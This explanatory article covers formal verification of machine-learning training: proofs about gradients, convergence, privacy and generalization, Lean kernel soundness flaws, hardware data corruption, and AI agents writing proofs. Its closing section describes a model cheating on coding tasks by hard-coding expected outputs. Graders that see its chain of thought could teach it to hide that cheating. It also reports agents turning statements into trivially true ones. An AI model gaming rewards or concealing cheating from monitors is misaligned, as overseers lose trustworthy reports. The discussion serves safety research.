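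The two bugs that Scalify missed were software bugs outside the graph, so Zulkifli and colleagues go too far when they write that verifying a model "eliminates the possibility of software bugs" as a cause of poor performance.

Engineers sometimes do not want exact equality. Batch normalization, for example, subtracts the mean of the batch and rescales the result. Many distributed programs use each chip's own mean instead, to avoid communication between chips. If one chip holds the values 0 and 2 and another holds 10 and 12, subtracting the overall mean gives −6, −4, 4 and 6, while subtracting each chip's own mean gives −1, 1, −1 and 1. Lu and colleagues explain that if the user allows this approximation, TrainVerify replaces it with the exact calculation during the check. The verified plan then differs from the one the chips run, and the proof does not bound the difference.

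## What has been proved about training algorithms themselves?

A program can carry out an algorithm exactly and still fail, because the algorithm may not work. Gradient descent with too large a learning rate makes the loss grow even if every gradient is correct. George and colleagues proved that their code for plain gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), but whether repeating this step lowers the loss is a separate question about the algorithm. Other such questions are whether the trained model will work on new data, how much it reveals about the people in its training data, and how much a few altered training examples could change it.

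### The perceptron

The perceptron, which dates from 1957, sorts examples into two classes. It predicts the class of an example x, +1 or −1, from the sign of w · x, where w is a list of weights. When it misclassifies an example, it adds x to w if the correct class is +1 and subtracts x if it is −1. It repeats this until it gets through all the data without a mistake.

In *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017) implemented the perceptron training algorithm in Rocq. They proved that the program stops and returns weights that classify every training example correctly, if such weights exist.

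The proof counts mistakes. Suppose w starts at 0, and some w\* of length 1 classifies every example correctly, with |w\* · x| at least a. Each mistake then increases w\* · w by at least a, so after k mistakes the length of w is at least ak. But w never points towards the vector that a mistake adds to it, since otherwise the prediction would have been right. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most M per mistake, where M is the largest squared length of any example. Together,

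a²k² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ Mk, so k ≤ M/a²

*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of an explicit bound on the number of mistakes the perceptron makes. For example, if M = 4 and a = 0.1, it makes at most 400 mistakes, however many examples there are.

Murphy and colleagues translated their Rocq program into Haskell and ran it on two datasets, one describing 150 iris flowers and the other containing 208 sonar readings from rocks and metal cylinders. The program took 275,227 passes to learn the sonar data.

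| Program | Iris | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq program, basic translation | 0.049 s | 95.4 h |
| Rocq program, optimized translation | 0.027 s | 2.14 h |
| C++ with exact fractions | 0.039 s | 6.56 h |
| C++ with floating-point numbers | 0.021 s | 49 s |
| Verified checker, given finished weights | 0.027 s | 0.3 s |

The Rocq program uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot invalidate its theorem. The floating-point program was about 160 times as fast on the sonar data, but rounding errors left it with weights that misclassified 2 of the 208 examples. On random datasets of 50 examples, it typically misclassified about 60%.

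The method in the last row applies the idea of translation validation, using a verified program to check the weights that a fast, unverified program found. Any weights that pass the check are correct, but the fast program may never find weights that pass.

The convergence proof covers only a single layer. If no weights separate the classes, the Haskell program runs forever, and Murphy and colleagues did not write a verified test for this case.

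### What one step of gradient descent achieves

For gradient descent, the basic result limits how quickly the gradient can change. A function f is L-smooth if, for all x and y,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

It follows that f lies below a parabola that touches it at x:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Setting y = x − η∇f(x) gives the descent inequality:

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖²

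If L = 10 and η = 0.1, each step lowers the loss by at least 0.05‖∇f(x)‖². This bound is exact for the function 5x², which has L = 10. At x = 1 the loss is 5 and the gradient is 10, so the bound guarantees a fall of at least 5, and one step reaches the minimum at 0, where the loss is 0. With η = 0.2, x alternates between 1 and −1. With η = 0.25, the first step moves x to −1.5, and the loss rises to 11.25.

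Adding up these guaranteed decreases gives a limit on how long the gradient can stay large. If the loss starts 5 above its lowest possible value and training runs for 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, at least one gradient has a squared length of at most 5/(0.05 × 10,000) = 0.01. However, a small gradient doesn't imply a small loss. In the earlier example with two minima, the gradient is also 0 at the peak between them.

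A stronger result holds for convex functions, which never rise above the line segment between any two points on their graph. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2024) proves in Lean that gradient descent converges to the minimum loss if f is convex and L-smooth and η is at most 1/L. In the standard form of this bound, the loss after k steps is within ‖x₀ − x\*‖²/(2ηk) of the minimum, where x₀ is the starting point and x\* a minimizer. Starting at distance 1 with η = 0.1, 100 steps bring the loss to within 0.05 of the minimum.

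Even tiny neural networks can violate both conditions. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. For an input and a target of 1, let the loss be

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The curvature in the direction of a is b², which is 1 at b = 1 but 10,000 at b = 100, so no single L is large enough for all weights. The loss also isn't convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). No L works for ReLU either, because its slope jumps at 0.

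If every activation function is smooth and the weights stay within a bounded region, some L exists. But a proof would need an upper bound on the curvature everywhere the run might go, and measurements at the points it visits give only a lower bound on L. A worst-case calculation through dozens of layers could give an L so large that the theorem would allow only tiny learning rates. Researchers therefore usually assume smoothness, as *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) does for deep networks.

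### Convergence with noisy gradients

Suppose the gradient estimated from a batch is unbiased, as in Certigrad's theorem, and its average squared error is σ². For L = 10 and η = 0.1, the descent inequality then becomes

average new loss ≤ f(x) − 0.05‖∇f(x)‖² + 0.05σ²

Once the gradient is smaller than the noise, the inequality no longer guarantees progress.

The usual remedy is to shrink the steps. Suppose a program estimates the average of a stream of independent numbers yₜ, whose standard deviation is 1, by repeating

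θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ(θₜ₋₁ − yₜ)

With αₜ fixed at 0.1, the estimate never settles, and its typical error stays around 0.23. With αₜ = 1/t, it equals the ordinary average of the numbers so far, so its typical error after 10,000 numbers is 0.01. Many convergence theorems require

Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

The first condition lets the parameters move any distance, and the second makes the accumulated noise die out. The choice αₜ = 1/t meets both.

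*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) proves a general result of this type, Dvoretzky's theorem, in Rocq for sequences of single numbers. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that the theorem was chosen because it implies convergence for several forms of stochastic gradient descent and for Q-learning. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method in which a program learns from rewards to estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation.

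*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning (which estimates future rewards with a weighted sum of features) converge with probability 1. The proofs allow each observation to depend on the previous one, as it does when a program learns from a continuous stream of experience. They do not yet give a convergence rate, so they don't guarantee how accurate the estimates are after any particular number of steps.

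Language models may speed up this work. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns published convergence proofs for stochastic optimization into Lean, including definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes another automated system, which produced 7,384 lines of Lean about an accelerated form of gradient descent. Lean checked the code in 155 seconds.

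People still need to read the hypotheses of such theorems. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) discusses a condition that would require, for small steps α in a downhill direction d,

f(x + αd) < f(x) + α∇f(x) · d

The right-hand side is the tangent line, and a convex function never falls below its tangent. A theorem with this hypothesis could be valid in Lean and still apply to no convex function. The corrected condition multiplies the last term by a constant between 0 and 1, so a function can satisfy it while lying above its tangent.

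### Will the model work on new data?

Even a run that reaches zero training loss may have memorized its examples. The most direct evidence that a model generalizes comes from testing it on fresh examples. If n examples are independent draws from one distribution, and nobody used them to train or choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(true error > measured error + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

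Here the true error is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same distribution. To make the right-hand side 1%, set

ε = √(ln 100 / 2n)

For n = 10,000, ε is 0.015, so if the model gets 5% of the test examples wrong, its true error is at most 6.5%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. If engineers use the same test to pick the best of 100 models, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once, and the margin grows to 2.1 points.

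A bound based on the training examples has to cover every model that training could have produced. With N possible models, the margin is

ε = √((ln N + ln 100) / 2n)

A perceptron for the sonar data has 61 weights, including the bias. If each were a 32-bit number, there would be up to 2¹⁹⁵² possible models. With only 208 examples, the margin would be about 180 percentage points, so even perfect performance on the training data would guarantee nothing about new readings.

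Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* (2019) presents MLCert, a Rocq framework for proving bounds of both types. Users can translate its perceptron into runnable Haskell or import networks trained in TensorFlow. For an imported network, the theorem requires no proof about TensorFlow's training code, because a bound computed from fresh examples holds however the network was trained.

The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face, which no proof about the code can establish. In the talk *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart (2017) warned that practitioners often wrongly assume that a test set accurately represents the inputs a system will meet in use. If a hospital tests a model on scans from one machine and then uses it on scans from another, the 6.5% bound no longer applies.

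More recent Lean libraries are meant to provide sharper bounds. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) replaces the number of possible models with a measure of how well they could fit random labels. Some results leave the hardest part unproved. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Lean checks every theorem, but any statistical claim a theorem depends on is assumed as a hypothesis. The paper states this openly, but a reader who saw only "machine-checked" could think the statistical claims were proved too.

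### Privacy and random noise

A trained model can reveal information about individuals in its data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring a random procedure M to behave almost the same with or without any one person's record. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. For a simple statistic, such as a count, M can add random noise to the answer.

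Rounding can destroy this guarantee. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 1. If the count is 0 and the noise is 0.0013, the result is 0.0013. If the count is 1, reaching 0.0013 would take noise of −0.9987, which the computer can't represent. Anyone who sees 0.0013 therefore knows that the count was 0.

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, avoid this problem in a Lean library called SampCert. Its programs draw whole-number versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise using exact arithmetic, and more than 12,000 lines of proof establish, among other things, that the draws follow the intended distributions. The library also proves that adding this noise gives privacy, and that privacy losses add up when a program releases several results. Amazon Web Services uses the verified samplers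 in its differential privacy products. The Gaussian sampler is also faster than an existing implementation of the same method.

Private training applies the same idea at every step. The program computes a gradient for each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit r. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry, and uses the result to update the weights.

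Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, proves general rules that can bound the privacy loss of such a loop. Rényi privacy measures the loss by a number ρ that depends on a chosen order α > 1. One noisy sum costs αr²/(2σ²), and the costs of successive steps add up. For any δ between 0 and 1, the total then gives

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

With r = 1 and σ = 100, 1,000 steps on the full dataset give a total of ρ = 0.05α. Taking δ = 0.00001 and α = 16 gives an ε of about 1.57, so one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 4.8 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ.

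This argument holds even if the gradients are wrong, as long as each one depends only on the current weights and one person's example and has length at most r. But errors after the shortening can be serious. If a distributed program counts every shortened gradient eight times before adding the noise, one person's influence is 8 instead of 1, so ρ is 64 times as large. The best choice of α then gives an ε of about 15.3, and the factor of 4.8 becomes more than 4 million. The loss may even fall faster, because the noise is weaker relative to the gradients.

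Sato also proves what he calls a rough bound for stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise and randomly chosen batches. The proof treats the noise as exact real numbers, while SampCert's samplers produce whole numbers. No published proof appears to cover a complete private training program. Such a proof would also have to show that the code chooses batches at random, keeps examples separate and shortens each gradient correctly despite rounding.

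### How far could altered data move the weights?

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the influence of training data without adding noise. The method calculates a set that contains every model training could have produced if someone had changed, removed or replaced up to n examples. If every model in that set gives the same answer for an input, those alterations could not have changed the answer. The method assumes that the starting weights, order of examples and training settings stay the same.

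The fastest version stores an interval for each weight. At each step, it computes an interval for the gradient and subtracts it from the weight's interval. This is safe but can be very loose. Suppose a program with one weight fits the average of ten numbers by repeating

θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − average)

If one of the ten numbers could be up to 1 higher or lower, the average could be up to 0.1 higher or lower. The possible final weights lie in an interval no wider than 0.2, however long the program runs. But interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ as unrelated, so it multiplies the width by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.9. After 100 steps, the calculated width is about 2,756.

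More precise versions encode several training steps as one optimization problem. Sosnin and colleagues compared them on a model with 10 weights and 128 examples, one of which might have the wrong label.

| Method | Total width of the 10 intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 s |
| Exact constraints, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 min |
| Exact constraints, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 min |

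They also retrained the model once for each possible label flip. For every weight, some flip produced the lowest value in the last row's interval and some flip produced the highest, so those intervals could not be narrower.

Only interval arithmetic was fast enough for the larger experiments, where it typically less than doubled the training time. On household electricity data, it gave useful error bounds for a network with 50 hidden neurons, even allowing for small changes to every example. The medical scan experiment retrained only the last layer of a small image network, with 6,000 scans per batch. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to that of the model before retraining. The guarantees generally weakened as networks grew, and useful ones often required large batches or few passes through the data.

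The theorems behind this method have ordinary written proofs, and no proof assistant has checked the Python program that computes the bounds.

The same kind of calculation can also support claims about a model's performance on new data. If replacing any one training example would barely change a model's predictions, the model cannot depend much on the particular examples it saw. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses this idea to bound the gap between a model's training error and its expected error on new data. The largest experiments trained classifiers on top of existing language models, so the guarantee does not cover the training of the language models themselves.

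## What must still be trusted, and what does a proof cost?

Even if engineers joined the proofs described so far into one theorem about a complete training step, a run could still go wrong. The theorem's statement might not capture what they wanted, an axiom might be false, or the proof checker might accept a bad proof. A compiler, library, kernel or chip might also violate the theorem's assumptions.

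Two older studies found that verified systems fail mainly outside their proved parts. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The errors that made CompCert generate wrong code were all outside its proved part. After its developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. All of them came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code, and none came from the proved protocols.

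### Statements that prove too little

Failed proof attempts usually expose a false statement, but not one that is trivially true. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered both kinds in *CompCert4Lean*, when they used AI agents to port CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared these with the originals before the main work on proofs began. The first comparison found that 1,091 statements had been reduced to `True`, which Lean proves at once, even though the translation had compiled without errors.

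Another theorem states that a suitably stored number below 2ᴱ fits a floating-point format with precision P and maximum exponent E, but its translation omitted the condition 0 < P < E. With P = 2 and E = 1, the number 1, stored as 1 × 2⁰, is below 2ᴱ = 2, but the format allows exponents only up to E − P = −1. The agents found this counterexample while working on the proof and restored the condition.

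People also write faulty specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with reference specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the references erroneous, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Earlier automated tests had flagged only 18.

CLEVER scores a new specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the reference specification. Any two impossible specifications pass this test. For example, a specification that requires an output to be both even and odd is equivalent to one that requires an output to be both positive and negative, because no program meets either.

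A theorem guarantees nothing about a program if its conditions can never all hold. "If η > 0 and η < 0, the program returns the true gradient" is provable for every program, including one that always returns 0. Engineers can guard against this by finding an input that meets the conditions, and by deliberately breaking the program to see whether the proof then fails.

Axioms are easier to inspect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Wang and colleagues checked 75,348 declarations and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Such a list would have shown Certigrad's temporary axioms about integrals, but a person would still have had to notice that they were false.

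### A false proof that passed the checker

In July 2026 a flaw in Lean's kernel caused it to accept a false proof. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 confirms that a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem.

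The flaw concerned user-defined data types. A type can take parameters, and a phantom parameter is one that the type's data never mention. When one type appears inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. The kernel dropped phantom parameters from this auxiliary type before checking them, so a meaningless argument could go unchecked and produce a contradiction. Within an hour of the report, the developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check these arguments, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An ordinary proof could not have triggered the flaw, because Lean checks the arguments when it reads a user's file. Kumar's file had to bypass that stage and send the definition straight to the kernel.

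An independent checker gives good protection only if it is up to date and does not copy the kernel's logic. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, did not have the kernel's flaw, but a week-old version still accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Lean4Lean, the checker written in Lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because it handles the types involved with code ported from the kernel.

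A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another such flaw with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes. Lean's August notes list five soundness problems, including these two. Two of the five affected even users of comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

Someone writing an honest proof by hand is unlikely to trigger any of these flaws by accident. The risk is greater when an AI system searches for anything the checker will accept, and when the result is too long to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, that runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Confidence in such a proof depends on the checkers, so the Lean Kernel Arena tests them on both valid and invalid proofs.

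### From the proof to the running program

Lean's kernel checks proofs about a function's definition, but a computer runs compiled code, and the two can give different results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an example in a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

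Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by running compiled code and recording the answer as an axiom. The company's researchers used it to prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who checks Lean's list of axioms can see that the command was used, because it adds an entry. But the list doesn't help someone who only runs the program, which could return the whole string despite a valid proof that the result is empty.

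For the ported CompCert, the trusted base includes Lean's compiler, the C compiler that processes its output, and Lean's runtime library. A verified training program written in Lean would depend on all three, plus numerical libraries and GPU kernels. The faulty PyTorch summation in GPT-4.5's training is an example of a fault in such a library. These faults are slow to trace. In one study that Wen and colleagues cite, half of the dependency bugs in deep learning software appeared in a different package from the one that introduced them. A proof can shorten the search by letting engineers rule out the proved code first.

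### Chips that compute wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The effect depends on which bit changes. Flipping the last bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 gives 0.50000006, which would rarely matter, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Distributed training spreads these errors. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model average their gradients, and a fault adds 1,000 to one entry on one chip. The average for that entry rises by 1, and every copy applies the same wrong update. Checking that all copies of a weight are equal would not detect the error, because they are still equal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on all participating machines.

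*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Llama 3's cluster had 16,000 chips, so Meta's figure is one event per 144,000 chip-days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one event about every day and a half. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only errors that somebody noticed and traced to hardware.

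The usual protections do not catch these faults. Error-correcting codes protect stored data but miss wrong results from a chip's logic. Generic hardware tests may not trigger the fault, so SDCHunter, a ByteDance system presented in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), replays the exact workload and data that preceded a failure. It dealt with 40 incidents in production.

Other tools check for corruption during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests one that recomputes part of the attention layer and checks for abnormal growth in the signal between layers. If either check fails, the program repeats the step before updating the weights. The researchers corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers at a time in the forward pass of two small language models.

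| Numbers corrupted | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The tool raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would needlessly repeat about 60, a negligible overhead, but an estimate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

A proof about software could show that a run-time check catches every chip error of a stated kind, provided the chip runs the check correctly. The proof cannot reduce how often chip errors occur.

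### Lines of proof and years of work

The usual benchmark for verification effort is seL4, an operating-system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, and roughly 20 person-years spent on the proof and its tools. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, verifying 100,000 lines of a training framework would take about 230 person-years.

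| System | Size of the development | Reported human effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | About 3 person-years over five years |
| Jacobi solver | 16,000 lines of proof for 60 lines of C | – |
| SampCert | More than 12,000 lines of proof | – |
| CompCert, ported to Lean | 392,000 lines, including the compiler | One expert directing AI agents for six weeks |

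The Jacobi solver needed about 270 lines of proof for each line of C, over ten times seL4's ratio, so numerical code may take even more proof effort than seL4 suggests. But the proof also showed that the solver converges and is accurate, which is a much stronger claim than agreement with a formula over the reals.

Verification can also make programs run more slowly. On 29 test programs, code from GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, took about 80% as long to run as code from CompCert, a verified one. A verified compiler can apply only optimizations that somebody has proved correct or can validate.

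Proofs must be maintained as software changes, because a theorem about one version of a framework may not hold for the next. Training software also combines packages that different teams update on their own schedules. Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 400 failed programs on a Microsoft platform, in which 35% of the failures came from differences between the developer's software environment and the platform's. A proof that assumes one version of a library may likewise not apply where a different version is installed.

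Proof assistants change too, as Certigrad's outdated proof shows. Lean 4.33.0 contained 208 changes, and one new default setting can stop existing proofs from working. Translation validation avoids some of the work of maintaining proofs. For example, TrainVerify checks each new training plan, so a change in how the framework makes plans does not break an old proof. Its developers still have to describe new operators.

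### When AI systems write the proofs

The port of CompCert shows how much AI has reduced the human labour. The agents completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. But the agents were translating proofs that already existed, and they read or wrote about 83.5 billion tokens. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and statements took 59% of those tokens, and the main round of proof writing took 27%.

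The agents also produced new proofs. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiler's output faster without losing the correctness theorem. It added three optimizations, each with a proof. One of them reorders neighbouring instructions, which is correct if neither uses the other's result and they write to different places. Programs from the improved compiler ran in about 12% less time than those from the original CompCert. In the Rocq version, the same model achieved only a 2% reduction and added no new proved optimization. That comparison rests on one attempt in each language, but the results suggest that agents could update proofs as code changes if the theorem stays the same.

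For short programs with a given specification, proof writing has become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 competition programs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The system rejected any change to the code or the theorem and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, so an agent could not succeed by weakening the claim.

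A few months earlier, the best model in the benchmark's original tests had solved 14% of the problems, but it had a single attempt and used a different verifier. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed up to 40 official checks, with unlimited trial runs in between. They work for the company that makes the verifier they used, though anyone with the files can recheck a Lean proof.

Engineers can conclude little from a failure to find a proof. At its lowest effort setting, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 stopped without proving ten theorems, within about two minutes each, but it proved all ten at its higher settings. An engineer needs a counterexample before concluding that the code is wrong.

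A correct result is harder to recognize when agents must also write the specification. In the CLEVER audit, the best system completed the whole task for up to 96% of the problems with sound starting materials. Under CLEVER's own scoring, the agents succeeded on at most 59 of the 161 problems, because the reference specifications were often wrong or based on a different interpretation of the English description. The 96% figure depends partly on the agents' own judgement of which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest system's work.

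Training code differs from these benchmarks, which are short programs that do not run on GPUs. Serbanuta and colleagues' verifier also has no model of floating-point numbers, so they replaced a floating-point square root in one program with an integer version. Until August 2026, Lean's built-in floating-point type had no logical definition, so Lean could compute 0.1 + 0.2 but could not prove anything about the result. It can now prove that the result differs from 0.3, but the new definition is only a starting point for a fuller library.

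### What cheaper checks find

Failures discovered late can waste a lot of computing and engineering time. In the Microsoft survey, failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the total but used 81% of the GPU time. On another company's platform, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure that had been escalated to them, according to a study that Wen and colleagues cite. A check that runs in minutes can therefore save more time than it takes, even if it doesn't prove the code correct.

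Jiang and colleagues report that TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 recreated silent errors and exposed six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. Existing methods caught only two of the same 20 errors, according to the University of Michigan (2025), where the researchers work. But TrainCheck can miss errors that break none of the relations it has learned from earlier runs, and a relation that held only by coincidence could cause a false alarm.

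Differential testing compares two programs on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions of CompCert on more than 18,000 programs and found identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. To test the comparison itself, they introduced faults into individual stages, and it caught every one at the right stage. Plumbline also tests its checks with injected faults. Where a tolerance might hide an error, Plumbline adds that error to a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the error.

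Nobody appears to have compared these methods with proofs on the same code and the same budget. The published results use different units.

| Method | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbline (tests against references) | 61 problems in 13 combinations of framework and model | About two months, with agents and human reviewers |
| TrainCheck (run-time checks) | 18 of 20 recreated errors | One training iteration per error |
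| TrainVerify (equivalence checking) | 14 of 14 recreated errors in training plans | Under a minute per error; up to half a day for the largest plans |
| Serbanuta and colleagues (proofs by AI) | 1,325 theorems about short programs | $1,792 and about 35 hours |

The effort figures for TrainCheck and TrainVerify exclude the time needed to build the tools, and each group chose which errors to study. Counting bugs also undervalues proofs. The competition programs had already passed an online judge's tests, so the $1,792 paid for assurance about every permitted input rather than for finding bugs.

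## Which properties of a training run could be proved in principle?

Suppose a training run has fixed code, fixed data and a fixed seed (the number that starts its random number generator), and its arithmetic always gives the same results. The run is then a finite computation. Write s for everything that the run carries from one step to the next, and F for the training step:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, Bₜ)

If a program can check a fact about the final weights, such as whether the 5,000th weight is positive, then anyone with enough computing power can settle it by running the training. They start from s₀, apply F to every batch and check the result. The full record of the run is then a proof, though an impractically long one.

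Proofs about a training run are therefore useful mainly when people can produce them before the run, or with less computation than repeating it would take. The time hierarchy theorem, a result in complexity theory, implies that no general method can predict the outcome of every program in far fewer steps than the program takes. There is little reason to expect, for example, that the exact value of a weight after a million training steps can be proved with much less computation than the training itself.

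Shortcuts do exist for facts that every step preserves. If a statement Inv is true of the starting state, and

Inv(s) implies Inv(F(s, B)), for every state s and batch B

then by induction Inv is true after any number of steps. The proof is no longer for a million steps than for ten. For example, suppose a program shortens every gradient to a length of at most 1 and then applies gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. Leaving rounding aside, each step moves the weights by at most 0.001, so after 1,000 steps they are within a distance of 1 from where they started. This is true for every dataset, but it is not very informative, because both good and useless models may lie within that distance.

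The properties that people want to prove concern the code, the flow of information or the outcome of training.

| Class | Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Right gradient | The program returns ∇L(θ; B) for every θ and B |
| Code | Right loss mask | The program's mask equals the official template's for every conversation |
| Code | Exact resumption | run(load(save(s)), B) = run(s, B) for every state s and remaining batches B |
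| Code | Held-out data never read | No run reads any file in the held-out set H |
| Code | Same result on every repetition | run(s, B, σ) = run(s, B, σ′) for all timings σ and σ′ of the parallel work |
| Information flow | Reward ignores the reasoning text | R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y) for every task x, answer y and reasoning texts c and c′ |
| Outcome | Accuracy | P(the model is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from the inputs it will meet |
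| Outcome | Behaviour on new inputs | Safe(x, f(x)) for every permitted input x, where f is the trained model |
| Outcome | Goals | No agreed statement |

### Resumption, held-out data and repetition

To prove exact resumption, a programmer must show that load(save(s)) = s and that the training step depends on nothing outside s and the batch. The first condition alone is not enough. If s contains the weights and the optimizer's state but not the position in the training data, the loaded state equals the saved one, yet the resumed run starts again from the first batch. In Lean, the second condition follows from the type of an ordinary function, which can use only its arguments. A Python function can also read a global variable, a file or the clock, so a proof has to rule these out.

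If a training program reads all its data through one function, a programmer can prove that this function refuses the held-out test files. But the same test questions may also appear on a website that the training data includes, so publishers of tests often add a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that marks a document as test material. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes using canary strings to exclude public alignment tests from training. A programmer could prove that a filter drops every document containing the string, but the proof would not cover a copy without it. The proof would apply to all future runs, whereas *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses cryptographic records to check afterwards whether one particular run used a given sample.

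A program can also give different results when rerun with the same seed, usually because the order of addition changes, which changes the rounding. Ten numbers can be added one at a time in 3,628,800 orders, and two matching runs show only that the orders used in those runs gave the same result.

A programmer can make repeatability provable by fixing the order of addition in the code, though this may force some chips to wait. Another way is to round each contribution to a whole number of tiny units, such as 2⁻³⁰, before adding. The program rounds each contribution separately, so the order doesn't affect the rounding, and whole numbers add up to the same total in any order if the total fits in the available digits. The proof must also cover other sources of variation, such as parallel data loaders and compilers that time several kernels and keep the fastest.

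Repeatability makes other checks more precise. Plumbline needs a tolerance for gradients partly because identical runs differ, so repeatability would allow a smaller one. Engineers could also repeat a step on a second chip and treat any difference in the bits as a sign of a hardware fault. Repeatability doesn't make a program correct, though, since a program that always returns a gradient of 0 is repeatable.

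### What the reward may depend on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an ordinary program or another model. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

The monitoring becomes less reliable if the grader sees the reasoning too. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by copying the expected outputs into its code, and admits this in its reasoning. A grader that reads the admission gives a score of 0. If the same code would score 1 without the admission, training can teach the model to stop admitting that it cheats rather than to stop cheating.

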